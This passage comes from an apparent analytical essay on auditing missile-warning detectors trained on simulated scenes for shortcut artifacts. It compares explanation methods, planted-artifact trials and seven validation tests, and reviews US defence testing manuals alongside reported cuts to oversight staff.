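In a separate experiment, 200 people judged whether to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. People who saw only the predictions of a faulty classifier gave it a median score of 4. Those who also saw an explanation, but did not know that the classifier might rely on a misleading cue, gave it a median of 3. Only the group that knew about the possible cues and used concept probes rejected it, with a median of 2.

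The results for unknown cues are less clear-cut than the paper's conclusion. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps could not reveal the fault when the inspected images did not contain the tag. But for three of the four map methods on hand X-rays, the similarity between the faulty and the normal network's maps was only 0.35 to 0.39, which the paper classes as weak. So the maps did differ, but an analyst usually has no normal network for comparison and would not know what the difference meant. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanation methods and argues that some may detect unknown cues.

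Unlike these participants, missile engineers can inspect images that contain the artifact even if they don't know what it is, because any artifact that marks simulated launches is present in the simulated launch scenes.

More recent methods go further in finding cues nobody has named. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, trained sound classifiers on recordings in which one class always came with an unrelated sound, such as applause with laughter. Four of the five classifiers that could have learned a shortcut did, and their average recall fell by 0.08 to 0.27 when the extra sound was missing. The worst affected, which recognized liquids, scored 0.85 with speech in the background and 0.58 without it, where guessing would give 0.50. On its own held-out test, that classifier scored slightly higher than one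 trained on clean recordings.

The team then isolated the parts of each recording that most influenced the classifier. Six audio models described these parts in words, and a language model looked for descriptions that recurred within a class. A description counted only if at least three audio models supported it. This process clearly identified three of the four shortcuts (laughter, male speech and speaking), but the fourth, wind, was described only as "continuous sound". Clocks did not appear in the results for the classifier that had not learned its shortcut, a ticking clock. The process also identified crowd noise in the applause recordings, which the team had not planted but which was common in the data.

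This is progress, since nobody had to specify what to look for. However, it would transfer poorly to missile detectors, because idealized noise fills the whole scene and has no everyday description, unlike laughter, which has a name and occurs at a particular moment. The process also made mistakes, such as describing applause as an explosion, and a person still has to decide which reported sounds are legitimate cues.

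*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) describes earlier work that automatically compares a classifier's saliency maps with those of a second model trained to predict a suspected shortcut. If both models respond to the same parts of an image, the classifier may be using the shortcut. For missile scenes, the second model could be the classifier that tells real scenes from simulated ones. Comparing its maps with the detector's would show whether the detector uses the places where the simulation is recognizable.

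Sparse autoencoders translate a network's internal activity into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that a person can understand each one. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), they have shown promise where data are scarce or corrupted, particularly when the misleading feature is simple. The paper also reports that they often fail on data unlike the training set, which is a problem here because a real attack would produce such data.

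Explanation methods can still be useful when there are real errors to explain. Mital and colleagues used one to improve an infrared vehicle detector, starting with the vehicles it confused most often in real images. They masked each image 1,000 times to make a map, combined the maps from 50 images, and compared the combined maps for correct and incorrect answers. Engineers of a strategic warning system could do this for false alarms, but they would have few or no missed launches to analyze.

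Saliency maps are also less informative for distant missiles. A distant missile covers only a few pixels, and its signature and simulated blur occupy the same ones. A map that highlights those pixels looks reassuring even if the detector is relying on the blur.

### Planting a known artifact

How well an audit team finds planted artifacts shows how far to trust its verdict that a detector is sound. A separate group secretly adds artifacts to the simulator, trains several detectors on the altered scenes and several on normal ones, and checks which detectors have learned the planted artifacts. The audit team then examines all the detectors without knowing which are which. A team that misses planted artifacts would probably miss unintended ones too. The normal detectors reveal whether the team is finding the planted artifacts only because it flags every detector.

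Adebayo and colleagues' study and the audio experiment both follow this pattern, which is why they can report how often the methods succeeded. Their results also show that a few trials establish little about the true success rate. At the same 95% confidence used earlier for launches, finding three of four shortcuts is compatible with a true rate as low as 25%. Even finding ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as 74%.

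Engineers can also vary how often the planted artifact appears in the training data. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) does this with a small network that classifies photographs of dogs, ships and cars. The experiment adds a coloured patch to the corner of some dog photographs and retrains the network with the proportion of patched dog photographs set at 17 levels from 0% to 100%. It then adds the patch to ship photographs and checks whether the network classifies them as dogs. For a missile detector, the same design would show how often an artifact has to appear in the missile examples before the detector relies on it, and whether the audit team has noticed it by then.

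The planted artifacts should resemble the ones engineers fear. A coloured patch is much easier to find than a slight change in the noise, so finding patches is only weak evidence that a team would find noise artifacts. The conditions should be realistic too. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares methods for correcting shortcuts under very limited data and strong misleading correlations, because safety-critical applications often have both. Even a well-designed trial measures only how well the team finds the kinds of artifact someone thought to plant, and a team that knows it is being tested may look harder than usual.

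### The tests compared

| Test | Real data needed | Artifacts it can catch | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the signature and retrain | None | All three kinds, if they survive the deletion | Flaws in the plume itself; whether the finished detector uses the artifact |
| Change one thing at a time | None | All three kinds, if someone thinks to vary them | Unsuspected artifacts; artifacts that back each other up |
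| Test on an independent simulator | None | Any kind that the simulators do not share | Shared physics, intelligence and attack scripts |
| Insert signatures into real recordings | Peacetime recordings | Idealized noise and rendered backgrounds | How the inserted missile is drawn; scenario conventions |
| Tell real scenes from simulated ones | Peacetime recordings, and real launches to check the missiles | Rendering regularities and idealized noise | Whether the detector uses the difference; mass attacks |
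| Saliency maps, probes and similar tools | None, though real errors help | Artifacts with a clear location or a name | Blur, noise, and anything in the missile's own pixels |
| Plant a known artifact | None | Measures how well the other tests catch the kinds planted | Natural artifacts unlike the planted ones |

Five of the tests need no real data, and the other two rely mainly on peacetime recordings, so engineers can run all seven without data from a real attack. Scenario conventions remain the hardest artifacts to rule out, because none of the tests compares the scripted attacks with a real one. Engineers can reduce the risk that a model relies on these conventions by writing attack scripts that break them, such as an attack that opens with three missiles.

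### What military rules require

The United States has rules for accrediting simulators and for testing AI. DoD Instruction 5000.61, which took effect in September 2024, requires models and simulations that support the Department of Defense's processes, products and decisions to be accredited for a specific purpose. Accreditation for training crews, for example, would not automatically cover training a detector.

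The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) applies when a simulator supplies official test results in place of live data. It requires testers to compare the simulator with live data, estimate its uncertainty and state the conditions under which it is valid. Where no live data exist, it suggests alternatives, including varying the simulator's inputs, comparing it with a more detailed model and consulting experts. Engineers may also check a simulator part by part, which would suit a missile scene because they can test the optics separately from the plume. Under the manual, a lack of live data may sometimes prevent accreditation.

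These rules concern the simulator's accuracy, but a detector can rely on an artifact even in a simulator accurate enough to pass. Testers choose in advance which quantities to compare with live data. If they choose the missile's total brightness and path, a simulator that gets both right could be accredited even though it centres every blur exactly on a pixel. The manual also doesn't seem to cover simulators that only generate training scenes, since these produce no test results.

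The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for operational testing of AI, the independent check of whether a system works under realistic conditions. It explicitly covers the missile defense system and focuses on models that learn from labelled examples, as missile classifiers do. Developers may train on real data, simulated data or both, but testers must keep an independent test set that the developers never see and that shares no examples with the training data.

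That independent set can be simulated too. A new batch of scenes from the developers' own simulator would share no example with the training set, but every launch could still have the same round blur. The manual requires the set to include some examples unlike the training data but does not specify how they should differ. It also directs testers to use existing scenarios, such as those for defence planning. If the developers trained on those scenarios, the test would repeat the same scenario conventions.

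The manual for simulators forbids testers from validating a simulator with the data that engineers used to build or adjust it. The manual for AI has no similar rule against training and testing a detector on the same simulator.

None of these rules requires any of the seven tests by name, but a tester could cite the AI manual in support of several. The manual lists combinatorial testing as an example of an advanced method, and the combinations of input settings tested could include changes to blur, noise and background. Test plans must identify which data are simulated and describe how the training and test data differ in origin. A tester could use these requirements to argue for a second simulator. The evaluation must consider whether people can interpret the model's decisions. Testers must also have access to the training data and the model's technical details, which most of the seven tests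 require. The manual tells testers to consider that repeated training on the same data can produce different models.

How much of this happens in practice depends on DOT&E, the office that oversees operational testing, which wrote both manuals and has lost much of its staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the Pentagon cut nearly 100 civilian posts there in 2025. In a June 2026 report, GAO found that remaining staff had taken on more programs, some outside their expertise.

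DOT&E also oversees fewer programs. According to Senator Warren's office, the Pentagon reported 251 programs on the oversight list on August 5, 2025, and removed 94 of them two days later. Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025) reports that several of the 94 were space and missile defence efforts. The AI manual requires DOT&E to approve exceptions only for programs on the list, so a program removed from it can depart from the manual without DOT&E's approval.

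Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the Pentagon's separate office for overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. Outsiders will also find it harder to learn what testers discover. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that DOT&E has removed all its public reports from its website, although the law requires it to publish the annual ones. The removed reports included the unclassified findings on the infrared warning satellites and on the shortage of accredited simulations for missile defence.
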